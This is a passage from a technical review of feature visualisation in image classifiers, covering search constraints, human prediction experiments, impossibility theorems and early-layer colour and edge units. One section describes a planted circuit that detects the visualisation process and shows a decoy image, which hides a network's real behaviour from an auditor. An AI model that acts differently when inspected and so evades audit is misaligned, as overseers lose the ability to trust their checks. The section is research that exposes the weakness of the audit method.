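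The low scores for MACO are hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, in which six other classifiers assigned MACO images to the intended class most of the time. The two groups used different ResNets and different settings, so rankings of methods seem to depend a good deal on who runs the comparison. VITAL's high scores are also questionable evidence of fidelity, because the reference images for a class are photographs of that class, and matching them should produce something that looks like it. If most photographs of a dog breed show a lawn, the class image may show a lawn whether or not the lawn raises the class score. Matching can restore information that the network represents but doesn't use, though not information that it discards before the matched layers.

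A still stronger constraint allows only images that a second neural network can produce. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and others introduced this approach in 2016 with the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $h$ into an image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish its images from real photographs, and the generator's weights change so as to make this harder. Once both the generator and the classifier are fixed, the search adjusts the list instead of the pixels:

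$$h^*=\arg\max_h\,a\big(G(h)\big)$$

This removes the speckle because the generator hardly ever produces any. *Feature Visualization* adds that class probabilities, usually a poor target, work well under such a strong constraint. But if a unit responds only to black and orange stripes, a generator trained on photographs may be able to make those stripes only on a tiger, and the visualisation would then show a whole tiger. A viewer couldn't tell from the picture which part activates the unit and which part the generator added.

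Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to state exactly how much the image model should contribute. They look for a whole distribution of images, $q$, instead of one best image. Among all distributions whose average activation is at least $m$, they choose the one closest to the distribution $p$ of natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as $q$ favours images that are rare under $p$:

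$$\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\ \ \text{with}\ \ \mathbb{E}_q[a(x)]\ge m\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

The value of $m$ determines $\beta$. As a rough example, suppose 90% of natural images have activation 0 and nearly all the rest contain the feature and have activation 4. Speckle has activation 12 but a probability of one in a billion. With $\beta=1$, images with the feature make up 86% of $q$ and speckle about 0.003%. With $\beta=3$, speckle makes up more than 99%. The method therefore reduces the conflict between activation and naturalness to one adjustable number, but doesn't remove it.

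Zhou and colleagues draw images from $q$ with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing noise step by step. Their procedure, EnergyDPS, pushes the image towards higher activation at every step. They tested it on features that a second network had extracted from one layer of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, but not on class outputs.

The researchers tuned each method so that its images activated 100 random features about as strongly as the best photographs did. The mean activation was 16.20 for EnergyDPS and 16.51 for MACO. EnergyDPS did better on two automatic measures of image quality. Four people also rated how clearly the images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4, and EnergyDPS scored 2.92 compared with 1.92 for MACO. A model trained to produce natural images should be expected to score well on image quality, and a clear meaning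 may still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint may miss evidence that matters to the classifier but doesn't look natural.

### Is a legible image a less faithful one?

Offert and Bell argue that the more legible a feature visualisation is, the less it shows how the network itself represents images, because each step that makes it legible replaces part of the network's representation with human ways of seeing. Constraints on fine detail first make the result look like a picture, and learned image models then make it show separate, coherent objects. In their account, a CNN has no such coherence, because it spreads each object over many units that also help represent other objects.

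Offert and Bell call the results *technical metapictures*, adapting a term from the image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell, who used "metapicture" for pictures about pictures. On this view, a feature visualisation is closer to an illustration than to a photograph, which is a trace of what stood before the camera, because the researcher has had to translate something non-visual into a picture before anyone can interpret it. They still consider such images useful, as long as people read them as reflections on the limits of machine vision.

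An undated essay from the Explainable Intelligent Systems project draws a related conclusion from how researchers work. Researchers adjust their procedures, look at the pictures and keep the changes that make the pictures more intelligible. This is acceptable as exploration, but pictures made legible this way cannot confirm that the network's units are intelligible. Yosinski and colleagues' choice of four settings out of 300 is a clear example of this kind of selection.

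Offert and Bell's thesis seems right for learned generators, since whatever the generator supplied cannot count as evidence about the classifier. It does not hold in general, because some networks, such as the adversarially trained ones of Engstrom and colleagues, produce legible images with hardly any constraint. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, finds it surprising that class images from such a network resemble animals, since it was trained only to tell them apart. In principle, stripes would be enough to separate zebras from horses. Photographs did contribute something to the images Evans discusses, because the search began with random images fitted to the statistics of training photographs. However, Engstrom and colleagues obtained the same concepts from starting images unlike the training data.

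The effect appears even without a search. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), the gradient at a single photograph follows edges and other visible features in adversarially trained networks, but looks like noise in ordinary ones. The effect does not require adversarial training either. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reports similar textures from networks trained to keep their explanations stable under small changes to the image. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) concludes that legibility seems to be a general property of robust models, meaning models whose outputs are hard to alter with small changes to an image. It also warns that claims about how human-like these models are rest mostly on visualisations of them.

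So illegibility depends partly on the model. This doesn't solve the problem with constrained images of ordinary networks, which Offert and Bell studied. Engstrom and colleagues found that constraints improved those images only modestly and might suppress useful features. A blurred image from an ordinary network might even look like an unconstrained image from a robust one, although the ordinary network is still sensitive to speckle.

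The thesis also needs a standard of fidelity, and Offert and Bell use the unconstrained image. One difficulty is that every search method makes assumptions. Plain gradient ascent on pixels gives steps of the same length equal weight, whether they change a fine pattern or a coarse one. The Fourier method measures steps differently and produces a much less noisy image, even though the activation function and its peaks are the same. The network doesn't determine how either method measures steps. The noisy image is therefore a product of both the network and a search method, and there is no special reason to treat it as the original from which the others depart.

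Whether noise is the right answer also depends on the question. Constraints make it harder to find which of all possible images activates a unit most, as the fall in class score from 12.4 to 3.22 showed. But people usually want to know what in a photograph activates the unit, and an image unlike any photograph may not show that well. Constraints also carry a risk, because photographs may contain fine patterns that the classifier uses and people overlook. The Explainable Intelligent Systems essay points out that nobody has conclusively ruled this out. If such patterns exist, a constraint that removes them hides part of what activates the unit.

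A more practical standard is whether an image helps someone predict what the unit will do. Fel and colleagues showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a class output more. Some of them had first seen visualisations of that output. People who had seen MACO images chose correctly more often than people who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualisation. Here the more constrained method was more informative, contrary to what the thesis would suggest. But the test only measures what people can take from an image, so speckle would score low even if it described the unit perfectly.

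Comparing several constraints on the same unit is an easy way to check which features of an image come from the network. Yosinski and colleagues recommend looking at all four of their settings together. If a pattern is coarse under one setting and fine under another, its scale is weak evidence about the unit. If an ear or a patch of fur appears under every setting, it probably comes from the network, unless all the settings share the bias that produced it.

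## How far feature visualisations can be trusted

Viewers may misread even the parts of a feature visualisation that come from the network. People who trust a visualisation usually assume that it helps them predict what a unit will do and that it shows how the network processes ordinary photographs. These assumptions need separate tests, because a visualisation could resemble the photographs that strongly activate a unit and yet activate it through quite different filters in earlier layers.

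### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

A direct way to test a unit's visualisations is to ask people to use them to predict its response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this for units inside InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, the participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Beside them were nine reference images with extremely high activation and nine with extremely low. These references were either optimised images, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, or other photographs. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

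In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs, and were close to chance without reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 72% of trials with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experience with CNNs made no significant difference, and using units picked for their clear visualisations did not help much.

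Since guesses are right half the time, 82% doesn't mean that people knew the answer in 82% of trials. If they knew it in a share $k$ of the trials and guessed in the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy}=k+\frac{1-k}{2}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad k=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

On this simple model, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with optimised images and 84% with photographs. Many publications present a unit with just one strongly activating optimised image. When people saw only one such image, their accuracy, which includes correct guesses, was 64%, and on the same model they knew the answer in 28% of trials.

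The set-up favoured photographs in one respect, because the images people had to judge were photographs too. Someone who has just seen nine dogs and must choose between a dog and a bridge can pick the dog without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, snouts or lawns. Borowski and colleagues anticipated a similar objection and replied that such explanations are mainly for understanding how units behave on natural images. That is fair, but it doesn't show that people understood what the unit responds to.

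A later experiment removed the shortcut by using two copies of the same photograph. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each copy. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Optimised images should help them choose correctly if they isolate what activates the unit. For example, a unit for dogs' eyes and a unit for whole dog faces may share their top photographs, but covering the snout should reduce only the face unit's activation.

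Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, took the test with different kinds of reference images or none. The group shown optimised images chose correctly in 67% of trials. Groups shown photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch scored 66% or 67%. The group with no reference images still scored 60%, and always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have scored 63%. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

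Without the shortcut, photographs no longer had an advantage, which suggests that part of it had come from overall resemblance. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people did about as well with each kind of reference image as with none, and such a hard task leaves little room for differences. The visualisation method may also matter, since people did better with MACO images than with Fourier images in the similar test by Fel and colleagues.

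Both experiments used InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two different photographs for nine networks. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of these responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80%, and no newer or larger network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The researchers didn't test optimised images on the two vision transformers because there was no accepted way to visualise their units. For the other seven networks, optimised images gave lower scores than photographs. Optimised images were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, which fits the legible pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained from such networks,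 but photographs still helped far more.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy dropped close to chance with optimised images as references, and it also dropped sharply with photographs, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others.

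One possible defence of the visualisations is that a unit responds to one thing when its activation is highest and to something else at moderate levels, so the reference images would show the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely because the activations they examined tail off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. I don't think smoothness rules it out, because a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, could mix them without leaving a gap in its activations. But even if this is true, the optimised images are still a poor guide to most of what the unit does.

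People's confidence was little guide to whether they had read an optimised image correctly. Confident answers were right more often than less confident ones for at most two networks, compared with almost every network when people were shown photographs.

### Which differences are large enough to matter

A difference can be statistically significant but too small to be useful. When planning their study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of at least 10 percentage points between two networks would be practically relevant. They chose this threshold after a pilot study found a difference of that size, so it is a convention, but a reasonable one to apply to the other experiments.

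| Task | Optimised images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, 10 participants | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Two photographs, 23 participants | 72% | 91% | – |
| Two photographs, one reference image | 64% | 73% | – |
| One photograph covered in two places | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points. By the 10-point standard, optimised images clearly help people tell extreme photographs apart, since even the lower score of 72% is 22 points above chance. The gap in scores between optimised images and photographs is also large enough to matter, at 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other. With a single reference image, the gap is 9 points, just short of the standard.

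In the test with covered photographs, accuracy was 7 points higher with optimised images than with no reference images, a statistically significant but small difference. The differences between kinds of reference image were negligible, and most of the differences among the nine networks were not significant. Optimised images therefore seem to be a useful guide to what produces a unit's strongest and weakest responses, but a weak guide to which part of a photograph matters or how the unit responds to photographs that produce less extreme responses.

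### Making a visualisation show something else

None of these experiments examined what the network computes between the pixels and the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first built proof-of-concept networks in which a unit's visualisation is unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

Their main device is a circuit of six units. Suppose that $F$ is the activation of the class unit for feathers, and that the aim is a new unit $A$ that behaves like $F$ on photographs but has the visualisation of a doughnut. The circuit needs a doughnut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, trained to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualisation. Two rectified units and a sum complete it:

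$$B=\max(0,\;D-kE)\qquad C=\max(0,\;F+kE-k)\qquad A=B+C$$

The constant $k$ must be larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. With $k=100$, $F=8$ and $D=3$, a photograph gives $E=1$, so $B=\max(0,-97)=0$ and $C=\max(0,8)=8$. The output is 8, the same as the feather unit's. An image in the visualisation process gives $E=0$, so $B=3$ and $C=\max(0,-92)=0$. The output now equals the doughnut unit's, and the gradient flows only through $D$, so the search produces a doughnut.

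The classifier can easily distinguish the images produced during visualisation from photographs, because the search starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. It correctly classified 99.49% of images not used in training. Geirhos and colleagues installed the circuit for every class unit of InceptionV1 and gave each one the visualisation of the unit 100 places away. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because of the classifier's occasional mistakes. They also made visualisations show the Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut unit with a filter that contains a fixed picture.

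Another method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added filters with a large negative bias, a constant that the network adds to the weighted sum before the rectifier. If no photograph brings the sum above 10, a bias of −10 keeps the output at zero for every photograph, but a visualisation that brings the sum to 40 would produce an output of 30. Each added filter contains some of the original unit's weights, so a search that raises the original activation eventually activates the added filter too. The added pattern then dominates the visualisation. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

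Geirhos and colleagues describe how a start-up could use such methods to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who audits it with feature visualisation. They conclude that the technique isn't reliable for auditors who didn't train the network, though they grant that the scenario may rarely be plausible. An auditor who could inspect the whole network might also notice a classifier that serves only to deceive. Inspection is a weaker defence against another method they cite, by Bareeva and others, which changes visualisations by training the network further. Replacing visualisations with the photographs that activate a unit most strongly wouldn't solve the problem, since Nanfack and others have shown how to manipulate those too.

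The manipulated networks show that a network's feature visualisations can fail to match its behaviour on photographs. But these networks had a circuit planted in them, so they don't establish that the mismatch occurs in ordinary classifiers.

### Do visualisations and photographs take the same path?

Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that feature visualisations and photographs produce inside an unmodified InceptionV1. If the visualisation of a cat class explains how the network processes cats, it should activate much the same units in the layers before the class unit as photographs of cats do. They used class units because it is already clear what each one should respond to.

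For each layer, they measured how similar the activations for two images are by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their exact sizes. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), for pairs from different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and for a visualisation paired with photographs of its own class ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$). They then put the result on a common scale:

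$$s=\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are. For example, if the correlation were 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between the visualisation and photographs of its class, the score would be (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1.

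Averaged over classes, the score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, a cat visualisation produced activations about as similar to those for cats as flowers, aeroplanes or pizzas did. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The low scores in the earliest layers are not very worrying. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might contain small patterns that differ from those in a photograph. The score is also hard to interpret when photographs of the same class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes, because its denominator is then close to zero. This seems most likely in the early layers.

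The middle layers are a bigger problem, since *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects. If a visualisation shows the features the network uses to recognise a cat, some of those units should respond to both the visualisation and the photographs. The later rise in similarity offers little reassurance, because the search was designed to raise the class score and the last layers feed almost directly into that score. Some similarity is therefore expected there, however the earlier layers processed the image.

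A perfect visualisation might still score below 1. Photographs of aeroplanes share a blue sky as well as wings, so an image of only the wings would resemble them less than they resemble each other. But a missing background can't easily account for scores near 0.

Geirhos and colleagues draw the sweeping conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. Their evidence supports it well for class images made by this method, but it is less clear that the conclusion applies to units in the early layers. A conv2d2 unit has only two convolutional layers below it, so an image can activate it through far fewer routes.

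They also recommend the comparison as a routine check on new visualisation methods, but warn that a method could pass and still be untrustworthy. VITAL, for example, works by matching the activations of photographs, so one would expect it to do well on this check whether or not its images are faithful.

### How much a maximum reveals

A better search method might bring the two paths closer together, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method that finds only the highest and lowest activations can guarantee accurate predictions for a general neural network.

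The theorem treats a unit as a function $f$ that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation in the same range. It assumes that the search works perfectly. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The user may apply any rule to this information to derive a prediction $\hat f(x)$ for every other image $x$.

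There is a lazy rule, which is to predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image. Its error can never exceed half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every unit $f$ and every rule, there is another function $f'$ that has exactly the same visualisation and satisfies

$$\max_x\big|f'(x)-\hat f(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

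An "image" with a single pixel is enough to see why. Consider the functions

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1)\qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x)$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ both equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, their minimum and maximum. But at $x=0.5$, when the pixel is half bright, $f_1$ is still 0 and $f_2$ has already reached 1, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A few rectifiers can compute either function, so the problem also arises for neural networks. The same example shows that the user can't even tell whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum, which is the subject of a second theorem.

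Assuming more about the function helps little. The result still holds if the function only ever rises or only ever falls. If the function is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards, the unavoidable error shrinks from half to a quarter of the range. A limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if the limit is tight.

Even a weighted sum of two pixels can be ambiguous. The functions $0.9x_1+0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1+0.9x_2$ are both lowest when the pixels are black and highest when they are white, but for $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ their values are 0.9 and 0.1. The ambiguity arises because the search stops at the limits on the pixel values, so the best image has both pixels at their maximum for either function. If the image instead has a fixed length, as in the edge filter example earlier, the best input is proportional to the weights and reveals the whole function. Geirhos and colleagues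 note that adding a constraint to the search could therefore make such functions predictable. A constraint can sometimes make a visualisation more informative about the unit, as well as easier to read.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for networks about which the user knows little else, but it doesn't imply that visualisations of actual classifiers are usually misleading. The function $f'$ only has to exist, and it need not resemble anything that training on ImageNet would produce. One version of the theorem covers trained networks, but it allows any training data. The error also refers to the worst image, not a typical photograph. And a researcher studying InceptionV1 can learn more about the network than the theorem assumes, by examining its weights and running it on as many photographs as needed.

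The experiments with people show that photographs with the highest activations can be useful evidence about a function without guaranteeing how it behaves elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues say that their argument extends to these photographs, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. People who saw such photographs still chose correctly 92% of the time. However, the other photographs they had to judge came from the extremes of the range, and scores fell when these were less extreme. The fall is consistent with people learning mostly about a function's peak from the photographs they saw.

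### Treating the image as a hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using feature visualisation, always in combination with other methods, to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. If a visualisation suggests that a unit responds to curves, for example, researchers can test the idea with images of curves that they draw themselves. If the unit responds as predicted, it no longer matters much which path the original visualisation took through the network.

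Researchers usually show an optimised image alongside the photographs that activate the feature most strongly, but these photographs can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues point out that when activations above a chosen cut-off are rare, many of the selected photographs may be only just above it. A slightly different cut-off could then replace many of the examples and change what the feature seems to mean. They demonstrated the effect on an artificial two-dimensional distribution, which does not show how large it is for real photographs. Looking at photographs from the whole range of activations is a sensible precaution, and would also have exposed the problem at the 99th percentile.

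Researchers can also test feature visualisation on a system where they already know roughly what it should show. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 uses the internal activations of a video network to predict the response at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Neuroscientists have studied the brain regions it covers for decades, though TRIBE v2 is not an image classifier and its video network is a transformer rather than a CNN. Bladon and Bent optimised still images for seven regions, with five random starts each and no learned image generator.

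Several of the results match what neuroscientists know. The patterns became larger and more organised from V1 to V4, which are successive stages of visual processing in the brain. Images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds mainly to faces, contained eyes, noses and mouths in every run. These matches are encouraging, but the researchers knew which features to look for, and they replaced one of the five face images in their overview with the clearest face their procedure had produced.

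The strong predicted responses to optimised images are a reason for caution. The optimised face reached a predicted activation of 0.34 in the face area, about four times the 0.08 for a portrait photograph. The image contains the right kind of feature, but because the predicted response is so strong, Bladon and Bent regard such images as exaggerated stimuli rather than typical examples of what the region responds to.

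The images for the parahippocampal place area were the most consistent. This region responds to scenes, buildings and landscapes, but all five runs produced parallel lines that the researchers could not recognise as places. Someone who didn't know the region's role would probably have concluded from these images that it detects lines.

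## Colour, edges and curves in the first layers

Guesses about a unit are easiest to check in the earliest layers. A unit there depends on a small patch of the image and is only a few layers of weights away from the pixels, so researchers can trace the weights as well as look at pictures. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes the Circuits project, an attempt to work out, unit by unit, how InceptionV1 computes its output.

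The project's researchers sorted the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families such as lines, colour contrasts and small circles. They used feature visualisations, the weights connecting each unit to the layers before and after, and the photographs that activate it most. They suspect that a few families reflect real divisions in the network, but they call many others conveniences, and they spent only a few minutes on some units. Olah gives the team's own estimate that it understood about 80% of the early units.

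Automatic labelling would still require judgement. One method names each unit after the annotated concept that best matches its activations across a set of photographs. For one unit in mixed3b the best match is "cat", although the unit seems to respond to whiskers that point left, which the list of concepts did not include.

### Stripes and colour contrasts

In every vision model the team examined, the first layer consists mostly of *Gabor filters* and *colour-contrast units*. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades towards its rim. Across the stripes, its weights follow a wave multiplied by a bell curve:

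$$w(x)=e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the combined width of one light and one dark stripe, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the pattern fades. For a filter 7 pixels wide, as in conv2d0, with $\lambda=6$ and $\sigma=2$, one row of weights is (0, −0.53, −0.76, 0, 0.76, 0.53, 0). This is a softer version of the edge filter (−1, 0, 1). Replacing the sine with a cosine moves the largest weight to the middle, and the filter then responds best to a thin light line. Other Gabor filters have stripes of different widths and angles.

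A colour-contrast unit compares the colours in two parts of its receptive field. Suppose we compute $o=B-(R+G)/2$ from the red, green and blue values of a patch, each between 0 and 1. Pure blue gives 1, pure yellow (red plus green) gives −1, and every grey gives 0. Such a value is *opponent*, because one colour raises it and another lowers it. A unit can then compare the left half of its field with the right half:

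$$a=\max(0,\;o_{\text{left}}-o_{\text{right}})$$

Blue beside yellow gives 2, and blue beside grey gives 1. A uniformly blue patch gives 0, and so does a black-and-white edge, however sharp.

InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than these textbook forms and the first-layer filters of other networks. The researchers guess that the gradient did not reach the first layers well during training, since the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but they cannot check this.

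### From edges to boundaries

A single Gabor filter responds to an edge only if the edge is in the right place and its light side faces the right way. The second layer, conv2d1, removes much of this restriction.

A unit that adds the rectified outputs of two opposite edge filters, as in the earlier example, responds equally to an edge in either direction. InceptionV1 has the filters needed for such a unit, because its Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights.

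More filters also make the exact position matter less. Suppose the image contains stripes that repeat every four pixels, and the first layer has the filters $A=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $B=(1,-1,-1,1)$ with their negatives. The table gives the rectified outputs as the stripes move right one pixel at a time.

| Pixels | A | −A | B | −B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
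| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each filter responds at one position in four, but the sum of their responses is the same at every position. The sum also no longer shows which side of the edge was light. The Circuits researchers call a unit that computes such a sum a *complex Gabor*, after the "complex cells" that neuroscientists describe in the visual cortex. The 1×1 filters of conv2d1 can only combine channels at the same position, which is enough to compute this sum.

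In conv2d2, 3×3 filters combine nine neighbouring positions, so its units can detect simple shapes. About a quarter of its 192 units respond more strongly to one long line than to a patch of stripes. For example, a unit's weights for a vertical complex Gabor might be 1 in the middle column and −0.5 in the two outer columns. A single vertical line activates only the middle column and gives 3, whereas a field of vertical stripes activates all nine positions and gives 3 − 3 = 0. A unit whose preferred edge angle changes from one position to the next detects a tiny curve or corner. One unit detects a very small circle. All these units respond moderately to incomplete versions of their pattern.

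Mixed3a has detectors for larger curves, small circles, eye-like rings and triangles. Mixed3b has detectors for spirals and S-shapes, crude detectors for very small heads, and many units that fit no family.

The name of a family of units can mislead readers about how the network uses them. Visualisations of the triangle units show triangles, but the next layer's weights mostly use these units to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many others to find convex outlines.

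The boundary detectors in mixed3b look like edge or curve units, both in their visualisations and in the photographs that activate them most. Their weights show that they combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, including a change of colour and a change from coarse to fine detail, and that the direction of the change hardly matters. This would be easy to miss from pictures alone, because an optimised image can contain all these signs at once without revealing that any one of them would raise the activation.

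### Colour after the first layer

Colour units also become more complex. A *centre-surround* unit compares the middle of its receptive field with the ring around it, so it might respond to a blue spot on yellow, regardless of edge orientation. Such units appear in conv2d2 and are still common in mixed3b.

Up to conv2d2, colour-contrast units compare roughly complementary colours, such as blue and yellow. From mixed3a onwards, many compare a colour with the absence of colour, and some units respond only where there is no colour at all. Almost all the large weights of these *black-and-white detectors* are negative and connect to colour units in the layer below. With illustrative numbers, such a unit might compute

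$$a=\max\big(0,\;5-2(c_1+c_2+c_3)\big)$$

where $c_1$ to $c_3$ are the activations of three colour units. A grey patch leaves all three at 0 and gives 5. If any one of them reaches 2.5, the output is 0. The researchers suggest that this helps to recognise black-and-white photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others.

Inferring a unit's colour preferences from its visualisation is risky. If an edge unit weights red, green and blue equally, its gradient is the same in all three channels, so the search makes pixels lighter or darker but never changes the differences between channels. Any tint in the finished picture was already in the starting image. If that image was nearly grey, the finished picture will be nearly grey too, and will look much like the visualisation of a unit that colour suppresses.

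The choice of colour coordinates also affects the picture. *Feature Visualization* uses coordinates that favour changes in brightness, so a unit's weak colour preference may hardly show. A search in plain red, green and blue could give a more colourful picture of the same unit.

Running a unit on photographs with and without their colour is a better test of whether it relies on colour. Rafegas and Vanrell based their colour selectivity index on this idea. According to *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025), the index measures how far a unit's activation drops when the 100 image patches that activate it most are converted to greyscale. A large drop means that colour matters to the unit, but a small drop does not show that shape does, since the unit may respond to texture or brightness.

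Rafegas and Vanrell also averaged each unit's top patches into one image to find out which colours the unit responds to. According to *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, a clear hue in this average means the unit responds to that range of hues, and a greyish average means it responds to a wider range. But a unit that responds equally to red and cyan patches also gives a grey average, even though it is highly selective.

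The hues that units prefer seem to follow the hues that are common in photographs. *Color in Visual-Language Models* found a correlation of 0.965 between the hues preferred by units in CLIP's image network and the hues in ImageNet. Some of that correlation may come from the measurement. The patches that activated the units most were themselves ImageNet crops, so common hues were more likely to appear among them.

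### Where the opponent colours come from

One likely reason CNNs learn colour opponency is that colour channels are correlated. Suppose red, green and blue each have variance 1 across a set of photographs, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The sum of the channels, suitably scaled, measures brightness and has variance 2.8, while the two remaining directions represent colour differences and have variance 0.1 each. Brightness therefore accounts for 93% of the variation, and a network has to separate colour differences from it before it can make much use of them, which it can do by subtracting one channel from another.

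Removing the correlations between the red, green and blue values in real photographs gives one brightness channel and two that resemble blue–yellow and red–green. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) predicts that CNNs will learn striped filters, each in one of these three channels, and finds such filters after training on ImageNet. The prediction concerns contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. The theory doesn't cover classifiers, though it makes their blue–yellow and red–green filters less surprising.

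Architecture also affects what the early layers learn. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) trained small CNNs on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and varied the second layer from 1 to 32 units. A narrow second layer is a bottleneck because everything the later layers receive passes through it.

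The test for opponency comes from neuroscience. The baseline is a unit's output for a black image. If some hues raise the output above this baseline and others lower it below, the unit is colour opponent. If some greyscale stripes raise the output and others lower it, depending on their angle, width and position, the unit is spatially opponent. A unit that passes both tests is *double opponent*. Testing for opponency this way is stricter than finding two complementary hues among a unit's top patches, since both hues might raise the unit's output.

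As the bottleneck narrowed, the share of colour-opponent units in the second layer rose, approaching 100% when only one unit remained. Most of these units were double opponent. Units in the next layer became mostly non-opponent. Networks with wide second layers did not show this difference between layers. Harris and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck produces an efficient colour code, from which later units can become selective for quite specific hues.

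This is a clear example of perceptual topology in the narrow, architectural sense, because changing the width of one layer changed what the units represented while the photographs and training method stayed the same. The training data also matter. Colour opponency was much lower in networks trained to read house numbers, a task where colour helps little.

The main opponent pair was green and magenta. To find out why, Harris and colleagues rotated every hue in the training images by 90 degrees. Most units' preferred hues moved only to the nearest extreme of the red, green and blue scales, so these preferences depend largely on how the image file encodes colour. But a smaller group of units had responded most to orange-red, and their preferred hue moved by exactly 90 degrees, so that preference must come from the photographs.

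The test is limited in two ways. It varies only the hue, so it would miss a perfectly balanced colour-contrast unit like the one above, which outputs 0 for every uniform colour. It also uses outputs after the rectifier, so a unit that outputs 0 for black cannot go any lower and can never count as opponent. This might partly explain why the researchers found no opponent units in networks with freshly initialised weights, which they take as proof that training produces the opponency. Their comparison with random weights that have the same mean and spread as trained ones is more convincing. These weights did produce some opponent units, but not the concentration in the bottleneck.

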